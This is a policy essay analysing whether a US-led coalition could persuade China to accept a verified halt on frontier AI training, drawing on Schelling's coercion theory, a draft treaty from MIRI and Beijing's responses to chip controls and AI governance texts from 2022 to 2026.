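No one has tested their forecast, because Washington has never offered Beijing a verified halt that binds both countries. After Xi's visit in late September, the two governments announced regular talks on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to slow anything down. The Center for American Progress, which wants the two governments to discuss slowing down, notes that Bessent based his objection on Chinese non-cooperation. A Chinese offer to stop would remove his stated reason for objecting.

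President Trump would have a reason to race even if China agreed to stop. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on September 21, and he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports. Someone who expects to win and thinks the winner takes everything prefers racing to a mutual halt. Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because it expects the other to, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage.

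The two camps also have different slowdowns in mind. Trump says slowing AI would help China because he is imagining the United States slowing alone, while Ma says it would help the United States because he is imagining everyone slowing except the Americans. Both could therefore be right, but neither has described a halt that inspectors verify in both countries. Under such a halt, neither side could fairly claim that the other would keep developing AI. Beijing would still complain about who was ahead at the start, and the United States would still want to win outright.

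### Whether coercion discredits safety itself

Some of the evidence supports the stronger claim that a coalition which used safety language to justify penalties would discredit AI safety in China. In 2023 Chinese AI figures attended an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and others signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that including them made safety legitimate as a possible policy priority, though one that ranked below economic growth. Chinese advocates with foreign contacts then set up the country's AI safety institute. Their influence rested partly on those contacts, and it might shrink if the same foreigners began demanding penalties against China, because scientists who warned of losing control of AI would sound as if they were defending the penalties.

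The September reactions show how this could begin. Many commenters on Liu's post rejected the danger along with the American companies that warned of it. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reported Chinese analysts' view that talk of a safety slowdown itself risks confrontation and vicious competition.

Other evidence from the same weeks points the other way. The Global Times report acknowledged that AI raises legitimate safety concerns. China issued the third edition of its AI safety framework, which added material on autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. In Washington, Xi called for human control over AI. So far, the American companies and their proposed remedy have lost credibility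 in China, but official documents still recognize the danger.

Chinese work on AI safety grew after 2023 even though the chip controls were already in force, so coercion alone did not discredit it. But this doesn't settle how Beijing would see universal safety rules, because Washington justified the chip controls by military danger, not by the danger of losing control of AI. Chinese scientists could therefore study loss of control without seeming to endorse the chip controls. Penalties that cited loss of control would remove that separation.

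Much would then depend on whether the coalition had stopped its own labs. If the labs kept running, Chinese scientists could not rebut the charge that safety was a pretext for gaining an advantage, and the coalition would have done better to cite national security rather than safety.

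## The case that the terms matter more than the justification

A government that only wants to keep China behind can claim to fear an AI catastrophe without giving anything up. If Beijing reasons this way, it will learn little from the justification and will look instead at what the coalition has given up and what it guarantees China if China complies. Someone who holds this third view can accept most of what Chinese commentators said in September about American motives and still expect Beijing to respond differently to better terms.

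### What the target expects after it complies

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat has to leave its target a choice. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he believes that standing still will keep him alive. In the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling added that the target must know what the other side wants and may need assurance about what it doesn't want.

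It is harder to make a target change what it is already doing than to deter it from starting something new. A deterred target can see that the sender keeps its promise, because it goes unpunished each day it complies. To force a change, the sender usually has to start hurting the target and promise to stop once it complies, and the target will wonder whether one concession will only bring another demand. Schelling doubted that a sender could settle this in advance without a long record of keeping its word. A halt is the harder kind of demand, because Chinese labs would have to stop work already under way. They would also have to stay stopped, perhaps for decades, so the coalition would need to keep some means of restarting the pressure.

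Schelling's book describes a supply cut-off that worked. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended on those supplies, and they withdrew. Truman had asked for one thing that the troops could do quickly and everybody could see. A coalition that withheld chips from China would be using the same method to enforce a vaguer demand over a much longer period, and against a rival instead of an ally.

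Strong states often fail at this. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) collects estimates that American threats succeed 18, 29 or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly, a political scientist, blames an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat believable tend to make the promise of relief less believable. For example, a president who wants severe sanctions may need Congress and several allies to impose them, and Congress or any of the allies might then keep the sanctions going after the president is satisfied.

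South Africa's apartheid government concluded that yielding to demands over its nuclear programme would bring no relief, because sanctions over its racial laws would continue. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq could go from 20% compliance to 70% and be treated as if it had done nothing, according to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021).

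Cebul and colleagues argue that power weakens a state's assurances, because a stronger state can more easily come back with further demands. They expect a reputation for restraint to make assurances more believable. They tested both ideas in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied whether China was the stronger or weaker military power in the region, and whether it had kept an earlier island deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. Participants found the threat more believable and the assurance less believable when China was stronger, and they found the assurance more believable when China had a record of restraint. They were more willing to give way when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The experiment put ordinary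 Americans in the position of the target, so it supports the general mechanism but does not show how Chinese officials would weigh an American promise.

Pauly recommends attaching each demand to its own penalty, so that a target gets some relief for meeting any one of them. This would be difficult with China, because Washington restricts chip exports over Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, and both reasons would remain if China let inspectors into its data centres. A coalition that included the United States would have to list the existing controls that would end when China joined. Even on the third view, the stated reason matters here, because a sender worried about dangerous training runs can lift its penalties once inspectors confirm that there are none, while one worried about the Chinese military has no natural point at which to do so.

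### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how Beijing could disregard a sender's words and still respond to its actions. Suppose there are two kinds of sender. A containing sender wants China to stay behind no matter what China does. A sincere sender wants to stop dangerous AI everywhere and would end the pressure if China complied. Beijing starts 80% sure that it faces a containing sender.

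Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If a containing sender would take some step with probability *a*, and a sincere sender would take it with probability *b*, then after seeing the step Beijing should believe in containment with probability

0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*).

Each row below starts again from 80%.

| What Beijing sees | Containing sender (*a*) | Sincere sender (*b*) | Calculation | New belief in containment |
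|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety justification | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.19) | 79% |
| A chip ban aimed at China | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.06) | 91% |
| A verified halt by the sender itself | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) | 25% |

The justification barely changes Beijing's mind, because both kinds of sender would offer it. The halt changes it a great deal, because a sincere sender is twelve times as likely to halt. Beijing would also notice if the sender didn't halt. With these numbers, a sender that cited safety, banned chips to China and kept its own labs running would leave Beijing 96% sure of containment. One that cited safety, banned the chips and did halt would leave it at 46%. (Both figures assume that, for a given kind of sender, each choice is independent of the others.)

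Four of the assumptions need defending, starting with the assumption that senders seeking containment would nearly always cite safety. Washington has cited national security since 2022, which suggests that such a sender may not cite safety. If only 30% of them did, hearing the safety justification would lower Beijing's belief that it faces containment to 56%. But this effect would last only until the rest noticed it and started citing safety too.

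The second is that a sender seeking containment would almost never halt. But a country with a narrowing lead might want a freeze to keep that lead. If the probability that a containment-seeking sender halts were 0.3 instead of 0.05, a halt would lower Beijing's belief that it faces containment only to 67%. The distribution of chips and access to existing models matter because they make a halt less attractive to a sender that only wants to stay ahead.

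The third is that the ban is aimed at China. Suppose the ban covered every non-party equally, and a sincere sender would impose it with probability 0.9. Seeing it would then leave Beijing 78% sure of containment, slightly less than at the start. The last is the starting belief. A government that began 99% sure of containment would still be 89% sure after a verified halt, and no single gesture would persuade it otherwise.

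The calculation also omits the possibility that Beijing would judge a sender sincere and still expect a later Congress or president to break the promise.

### The terms in MIRI's draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would put the United States and China in charge. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, appoints the head of a technical agency and can veto the agency's decisions. Nobody could outvote either country, unlike in the version on the book's website. Each would also receive everything the agency learned and run its own verification effort.

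The draft would limit new training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations and ban further training of older models above 10<sup>23</sup>. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors inside the data centre, and either could refuse. A Chinese inspector in Texas could therefore stop an American company from training a fairly small model. A government that only wanted to contain China would be very unlikely to offer this.

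Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and accept continuous checks on how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues point out that chips gathered in declared places are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a member cheats. For Beijing, making its chips easier to disable is a danger. Pauly recalls that when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications, which left it less able to resist the next demand. A register of Chinese clusters would similarly weaken China's position by giving the coalition a list of targets.

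The draft offers some protection against this. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, and a surprise inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own suspected sites, which would reassure Beijing but make cheating harder to catch.

The penalties for states outside the agreement go well beyond current American controls. Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines for making them. They would also need the agency's permission to sell non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, which include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The draft is more lenient than Washington's November rule in one way, because a non-party could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre, although Scher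 and colleagues say members could stop this too.

As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence. Any training above the limits without the agency's approval would count as such a project, so if China stayed outside the agreement, it could be attacked merely for training a successor to its current models. Here the draft does include the kind of assurance Schelling wanted, because a state that attacked would have to publish its conditions for stopping and stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous activity had ended.

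A state that joined could own large numbers of AI chips, run existing models on them and buy more, since sales between members would normally go through. But every transfer of chipmaking machines would need the Executive Council's consensus, even between two companies in the same country, and the council would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the machines or leave the agreement. The draft would also restrict research into better chip designs and manufacturing methods. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. That is a sensible worry, but China would regain access to foreign chips while losing much of its freedom to make better ones. Its reluctance to let in the H200s that Washington approved suggests that Beijing would consider this a poor trade.

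The draft also lacks a full path to membership. None of its fifteen articles specifies how an outside state applies, how quickly the members must answer or whether a founder may refuse. This matters little if China joins from the start, as the drafters expect, but it would be the most important omission for a coalition that formed without China.

### Founder or late joiner

Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both China and the United States. MIRI agrees for a practical reason. China is trying to reproduce each step of the chip supply chain, so if it stayed outside, its own chip industry would be the main gap in the controls. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, almost nobody else would be able to make the best AI hardware.

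If China were a founding member, it would have helped write the rules, so there would be little question of one side pressuring the other. If the first group formed without China, someone would have to redraft the parts that give it equal control, and China might then be offered the terms for ordinary members. Under those terms, it could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. The founders' inspectors would decide whether Chinese training runs went ahead, while Chinese inspectors would have no say over American ones. The founders could also block a sale of chipmaking machines from one Chinese company to another.

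To leave, a member would have to give twelve months' notice, then hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. It could still be attacked afterwards if it resumed dangerous work. The founders could amend the agreement by consensus among themselves. If China joined late, it could therefore comply, lose the means of resisting, and then face new obligations it could not block, which is Schelling's second-mile problem. If China were a founder, it would face the same exit terms but could veto amendments.

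A founding group of states could narrow the difference by promising China a founder's seat whenever it joined, with the same veto and the same right to send inspectors into other members' data centres. The promise would need to be in the treaty from the start, because if the council acts by consensus, any founder could later refuse China a seat. China has been refused before, when the states that coordinate limits on missile exports turned down its application to join them.

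Members could also earn some trust before asking for much. Scher and colleagues sketch early stages in which Washington and Beijing would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, set up secure communication channels, and warn each other of major training runs. Each kept promise would add to the record of restraint that Cebul and colleagues found useful. But building that record would take time, and the danger that supposedly justifies the agreement would keep growing in the meantime.

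### Whether Beijing could believe an American promise

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the most awkward precedent, because its American negotiators did much of what Pauly recommends. They bargained only over the nuclear programme, leaving out missiles and foreign policy. They separated the sanctions the deal would lift from the rest, and arranged legislation that limited Congress's role in lifting them. China was one of the six powers that negotiated with Iran. President Trump nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues cite both the sanctions relief and the air strikes as precedents for their enforcement clauses, but do not mention the withdrawal in between.

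Smaller bargains have failed more quickly. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil money, which was moved to Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had spent any of it. Libya kept its side of a 2003 agreement to abandon its nuclear programme, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi. Pauly draws a more hopeful lesson from Libya, because Qaddafi accepted the deal after patient efforts to reassure him. Both lessons are probably right, since assurance can persuade a government to sign, but other governments will consider what happened afterwards when they are offered a deal.

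China is also far stronger than Iran or Libya, and could hurt the United States if Washington broke its word. That should make an American promise to China more credible than one to Libya. But complying would weaken China in AI, the area where it would most want to retaliate.

American chip policy gives Beijing closer evidence. When Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits, Chinese buyers could reasonably conclude that staying within the limits offers no protection. Washington's later decision to allow H200 sales favoured China, but it would hardly encourage compliance either, since China had done nothing to earn it. If Washington can tighten or ease restrictions regardless of compliance, a government might as well wait and build its own chips.

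A larger coalition might help. Pauly notes that when one of the states applying pressure breaks a bargain, others that keep it can reduce the damage to the target. The Netherlands and Taiwan could promise to keep supplying a compliant China whatever Washington did. But the promise would be worth little as long as Washington claimed the right to block foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Giving up that right for members in good standing would be a substantial American concession, and Beijing could check the change in the published rules.

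Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised a more immediate difficulty in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants Chinese cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Current American policy does not answer that question. Schelling had warned about this kind of demand, writing that "Stop where you are" is simple while "cooperate" is "inexact and open-ended".

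A coalition could answer her with a series of small exchanges. China might open one large data centre to inspectors and receive a fixed number of chips for use there, then open a second and receive more. If Washington broke off after the first exchange, China would have lost the secrecy of one site but kept the chips, which remain useful for several years. Delivered chips are therefore a better assurance than a promise of future sales, provided the sender can't switch them off. The draft, however, allows for remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. China could veto their use if it were a founding member, but if it joined late, its former adversaries could turn off the chips it had bought.

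Scher and colleagues also suggest a way to make leaving harder. The United States and China could each install switches that let the other permanently shut down its large clusters. Schelling described how a sender may demand hostages when compliance has to last, and here each side would hold the other's clusters hostage. Beijing would not have to trust an American promise, because it could shut down data centres in Texas if Washington broke it. Neither country's armed forces would welcome the arrangement, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could do enormous damage. But an American government that accepted it would give Beijing far better evidence of its intentions than a preamble about human extinction would.

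## What Beijing rejected and accepted in AI governance, 2022 to August 2026

On October 18, 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China's commerce ministry accused it of "unilateral bullying", according to BusinessToday's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023). The same day, at a forum in Beijing, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asked developers everywhere to keep AI under human control. Two weeks later, at Bletchley Park, China and the United States both signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from AI.

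Chinese officials mostly used different language in responding to safety rules and to chip controls, which suggests they didn't see the rules as chip controls in disguise. But the safety texts they accepted required very little of China, so the difference may only show that governments object to measures that hurt them.

### The stock charges

Chinese ministries answer American controls with a small set of phrases, and in October 2022 the main one was "hegemony". On October 10 the commerce ministry called the first chip controls "an act of scientific and technological hegemony", according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022). The foreign ministry said they would "isolate and backfire" on the United States, according to The Independent's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022).

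By October 2023 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) was accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". World trade rules let a government restrict trade to protect its essential security, and MOFCOM's charge is that Washington uses this exception to hold back a commercial rival. MOFCOM repeated the charge in October 2025, when Washington blacklisted more Chinese companies, and on April 25, 2026, about a bill in Congress meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. MOFCOM did not soften its language at the prospect of more countries joining the controls, but the controls would still have targeted China.

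In August 2026 MOFCOM applied the phrase to American restrictions on drones, household routers and submarine cables, so its use in a statement about chips is weak evidence of how Beijing regards AI in particular.

Beijing also does not object to security as a reason for restricting trade. In October 2025 it imposed broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. MOFCOM justified the controls by the metals' military uses and called China "a responsible major country". Washington gives much the same reason for restricting chip exports. But Beijing rejects the American claim that Chinese purchases threaten American security, and it might equally reject an American claim that Chinese AI threatens everyone.

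"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to what people do in another, as Washington does with its rules on foreign-made chips and tools. When Washington extended these rules on December 2, 2024, and blacklisted 136 more Chinese entities, China's commerce ministry accused it of "economic coercion" and of interfering in China's trade with third countries, according to Global Times. A treaty would give Beijing less reason to make this complaint, because each member would restrict its own exporters under its own law. But Beijing's own October 2025 rules also applied abroad, covering some products made in other countries with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths.

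Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used "small yard, high fence" to describe a US policy of guarding a few technologies closely and leaving other trade alone. Chinese officials use the phrase as an accusation. Xi told Biden in Lima in November 2024 that a major country should not behave this way. Two weeks later, BIS used the phrase with approval when it announced the December controls, which it said were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair its domestic chip industry. Chinese officials who call this containment can cite those stated aims. A coalition that included the United States would have to explain why its aims were no longer the ones BIS had published.

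### A worldwide rule that left China out

In January 2025 Washington came closer to a worldwide rule with the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme that the Trump administration soon abandoned. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) used milder terms, including in its title, but still cited national security. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries had limits they could raise by agreement with Washington, and China had no way to qualify.

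The commerce ministry objected at once that the rule would obstruct third parties' normal trade with China, according to China Daily's *Ministry* (2025). The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to the tiers, saying Washington was admitting countries it considered close and shutting out the rest. He said its "real purpose" was to deny developing countries the right to progress, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). In the same answer, he called China an active advocate of global AI governance and cited Xi's 2023 initiative and a UN resolution China had sponsored.

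Guo was therefore separating AI governance from technology controls, which fits the proposition. But he counted a worldwide scheme with a more responsible-sounding purpose among the controls. A coalition could not expect a better reception just because its rules applied to many countries. It would at least have to let China qualify for the top tier, which Washington never offered.

### When Beijing retaliated

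Chinese ministries condemned nearly every American measure but retaliated against fewer. The quickest retaliation followed the December 2024 controls. On December 3, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "maliciously suppressing China's technology progress" and the commerce ministry imposed its own restrictions (WorldECR, 2024). It stopped approving, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened checks on graphite. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce and has since extended the suspension to January 27, 2027 (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*).

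In September 2025 Washington blacklisted another group of Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said that national security was a "pretext" and that the United States was putting its own interests above others' development. The same month the ministry opened an investigation into whether American chip measures discriminated against China, and called the measures "containment and suppression". Such an investigation does little harm to American companies at first, but it gives Beijing a legal basis for penalties later.

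The rare earth controls did far more damage, and their cause is harder to establish. Beijing imposed the first set in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It expanded them on October 9, the day after Washington announced more blacklistings, but the commerce ministry described this as an improvement to China's own legal system rather than a reply. After Trump and Xi met that autumn, Beijing suspended the October expansion, and has extended the suspension into January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

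Beijing issued several statements in 2026 without retaliating. When the US Commerce Department closed what it called loopholes in the chip rules, China's commerce ministry asked it on June 4 to "stop discriminatory measures against China" but announced no countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Two months later, Beijing retaliated against US restrictions on telecoms equipment and the blacklisting of more than 40 Chinese entities over forced labour. It tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, added six more American entities to a list of targets and described its response as restrained.

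Washington's stated reason for restricting chips barely changed over these four years, so it can't explain why Beijing retaliated in some months and not in others. The state of the trade truce and China's leverage seem to explain the timing better. If so, retaliation against a coalition would probably depend heavily on what China could withhold from its members, whatever reasons they gave for their agreement.

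### Companies that got off a list

The commerce ministry's October 2022 reply also praised BIS's recent removal of nine Chinese companies from its "unverified list", though it condemned the addition of 31 others. The list names foreign companies whose use of American goods BIS officials have been unable to check, and exporters must complete extra procedures to supply them. The ministry credited the removals to the "joint efforts" of both governments and said they showed that sincere cooperation could produce solutions good for companies in both countries.

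BIS had also announced that it would move a company to a stricter blacklist if the company's government kept preventing a check. By December 2022, Chinese officials had allowed enough checks for about two dozen more companies to come off the unverified list.

In this case a rival applied pressure unilaterally, citing its own security and accepting no matching limit on itself. Beijing cooperated anyway, most likely because companies that passed a check could leave the list. This is evidence that assurance can matter more than justification, but on a small scale. The inspectors wanted to know where some imported goods had gone, and no Chinese company had to stop building anything. A visit to confirm that a machine is where its buyer said it would be is much less intrusive than continuous monitoring of a national AI programme.

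### What Beijing proposed in 2023

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is China's fullest early statement of the AI rules it wants. Beijing proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and asked developers to make systems that others could review, monitor and trace. It also wanted equal rights, opportunities and rules for every country. Within days, China's UN ambassador sent the text to the secretary-general under agenda items that included information security and the treaty banning biological weapons (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

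Advocates of a halt could use much of this language, since inspectors in data centres would be one way to review and monitor AI. But Beijing asked developers to make their systems traceable and did not offer to let foreign governments trace them.

China also used the initiative to complain about chip controls. It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing asked for safety rules and objected to technology controls in the same document, so it clearly distinguishes between them. But a coalition that denied China chips until it joined would do several of the things China opposed.

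Members could answer that a group with a published path to membership is not exclusive, and that their purpose was to obstruct one kind of dangerous training, not a country's AI development. The word "unilateral" would be harder to answer. In UN debates, China and many developing countries use it for economic penalties that the Security Council has not authorized, even when a group of states imposes them together. Penalties imposed by thirty countries could therefore still count as unilateral. The Council could remove this objection by authorizing the penalties, but China could veto that.

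Beijing also asked for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies. A halt agreement could meet the request for consensus only if China helped write it. The members of an agreement formed without China would also be unlikely to think they had time for a gradual approach.

### What Beijing signed

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the best evidence that safety language from a Western government doesn't by itself provoke Beijing. Britain, a close American ally, called the meeting and led the drafting. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the declaration, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic" harm, deliberately or not. But they promised only to study the risks together and encourage safer development. The declaration didn't limit training, require inspections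 or penalize countries that didn't sign.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States sponsored the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China sponsored the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, and the United States supported it. Neither resolution is binding, and the March one left out military AI. Still, Beijing was willing to co-sponsor an American resolution on AI safety while American chip controls were in force.

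In Lima that November, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This text most resembles a halt in form among those China accepted, because it names a specific thing AI should not do and applies equally to both countries. It was also easy to accept. Washington had already adopted the principle as policy, and neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The two leaders arranged no inspections, so Beijing made no concession that anyone could verify.

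China continued to take part in safety work as the controls tightened. The Cairo Review essay describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Rule, at which China introduced a network of institutes that test models and study their risks. The essay also argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime. The record up to 2026 only partly supports that argument. The controls did not stop China from signing general statements or sending scientists to meetings, but no one had yet asked it for anything it would have wanted to refuse out of anger over chips.

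### What Beijing built

At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in Shanghai. China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference, according to Fudan University. The plan covered shared infrastructure, open-source models, common standards and safety testing, and relied entirely on voluntary cooperation.

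Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on July 16, 2026. It began with 29 founding members, and its stated aims are to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organization operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November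 the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

In 2023 Beijing supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. Three years later it had its own organization, which is based in China and does not include the United States. The Center for American Progress describes it as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's group on AI supply chains. On that reading, the organization would be as much a way to compete for third countries as to govern AI. The foreign ministry says it will focus on practical help for developing countries. Neither Beijing nor its partners have announced limits on AI or penalties for governments that stay out.

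The organization could still help with a halt, because Beijing might accept a limit more readily from a body it founded than from one it had to apply to join. But members who joined for training and cheap models might leave if Beijing asked them to help enforce restrictions on computing.

### What Beijing declined

China has declined to endorse at least one AI text that carried no penalties. In September 2024 South Korea and several partners held a summit in Seoul on military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its nonbinding "Blueprint for Action". China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent delegations but did not endorse it. In February 2023 China had endorsed a vaguer "call to action" at the first summit in the series, in The Hague.

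Beijing gave no detailed public explanation for its refusal. The Seoul text included human control over nuclear weapons, which Xi affirmed in Lima two months later, so disagreement with the general principle can't be the whole explanation. The wording may be part of the reason. In Seoul, governments asked for human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, which could cover early-warning and intelligence systems, while Xi and Biden spoke only of the decision itself. Beijing may also have preferred to commit directly to Washington, as one great power to another, rather than sign a document that American allies had drafted.

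Each explanation would make it harder to get Beijing to accept a halt. If the wording was the obstacle, Beijing becomes more cautious as rules get closer to specific military systems, and a halt would need very specific rules. If the forum was the obstacle, a founding group made up largely of American allies would start at a disadvantage, even if the rule applied equally to every country and the fear of catastrophe was sincere.

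### The record side by side

The table leaves out rules that China makes for its own companies, which no foreign government asked it to accept.

| Case | Author | Stated reason | Was the United States bound? | Cost to China | Penalty for refusal | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from 2022 | United States | National security | No | High | Controls apply whatever China does | Condemned, with occasional retaliation |
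| Unverified list, 2022 | United States | Checking how buyers use American goods | No | Low | Extra procedures, then a blacklist | Condemned additions, but allowed checks |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | United States | National security and "responsible diffusion" | No | High | China could not qualify | Condemned |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | Equal development and human control | No, a proposal only | None | None | Proposed |
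| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Britain | Serious, even catastrophic, harm | Yes, by the same voluntary promises | Very low | None | Signed |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | United States | Safe and trustworthy AI | Yes, by the same non-binding text | Very low | None | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | China | Help for developing countries | Yes, by the same non-binding text | Low | None | Proposed |
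| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | South Korea and partners | Responsible military use | Yes, by the same voluntary promises | Low, but close to military systems | None | Declined |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | China and the United States | Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes, by a political promise | Very low | None | Agreed |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | China | Cooperation and safety | No, a proposal only | Low | None | Proposed |
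| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China | Beneficial, safe and fair AI | No, not a member | The work of hosting it | None announced | Founded and ratified |

China accepted or proposed seven texts, none of which carried a penalty for refusing. Its acceptance therefore shows that it tolerates safety language, including language about catastrophe, from Western governments as well as its own diplomats, but not that it would tolerate coercion that a coalition justified in that language. If Britain had announced at Bletchley that governments that stayed away would lose access to advanced chips, we cannot tell from the record whether Beijing would still have signed or would have refused and called the signatories an exclusive group.

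The record also cannot show which feature of the chip controls Beijing objects to. Almost everything China accepted either required little of it and applied to the United States on the same terms, or came from China itself. Because these measures differ from the chip controls in so many ways, Beijing's stated reason for objecting to the controls might explain much of the difference in its response, or none of it.

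The record is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that Beijing treats any Western talk of AI danger as containment. Advocates of universal rules can also quote some of Beijing's own commitments back to it. Beijing has asked for equal rules and human control, so it would have to explain why it opposed a rule that offered both. But it could do so by citing its own objection to unilateral coercive measures, which makes no exception for safety.

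### State television's two conditions

Chinese statements in the summer of 2026 came closer to naming terms. On July 27 the commerce ministry responded to American threats to punish Chinese AI companies for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The ministry denied the accusations, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism", a phrase that recalls its first reply of October 2022. In the same statement it asked Washington for more dialogue on AI and joint work on governance. Beijing was responding to complaints about stolen intellectual property, not to a safety demand, but it was willing to discuss governance while threatening to retaliate over sanctions.

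Around the end of August, before planned talks with Washington, many readers abroad took a CCTV post about separating security threats from technological competition as a statement of China's conditions. The post also set a second condition, that Washington "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". CCTV wrote that the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic and let third parties audit them before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI capabilities that could do serious harm.

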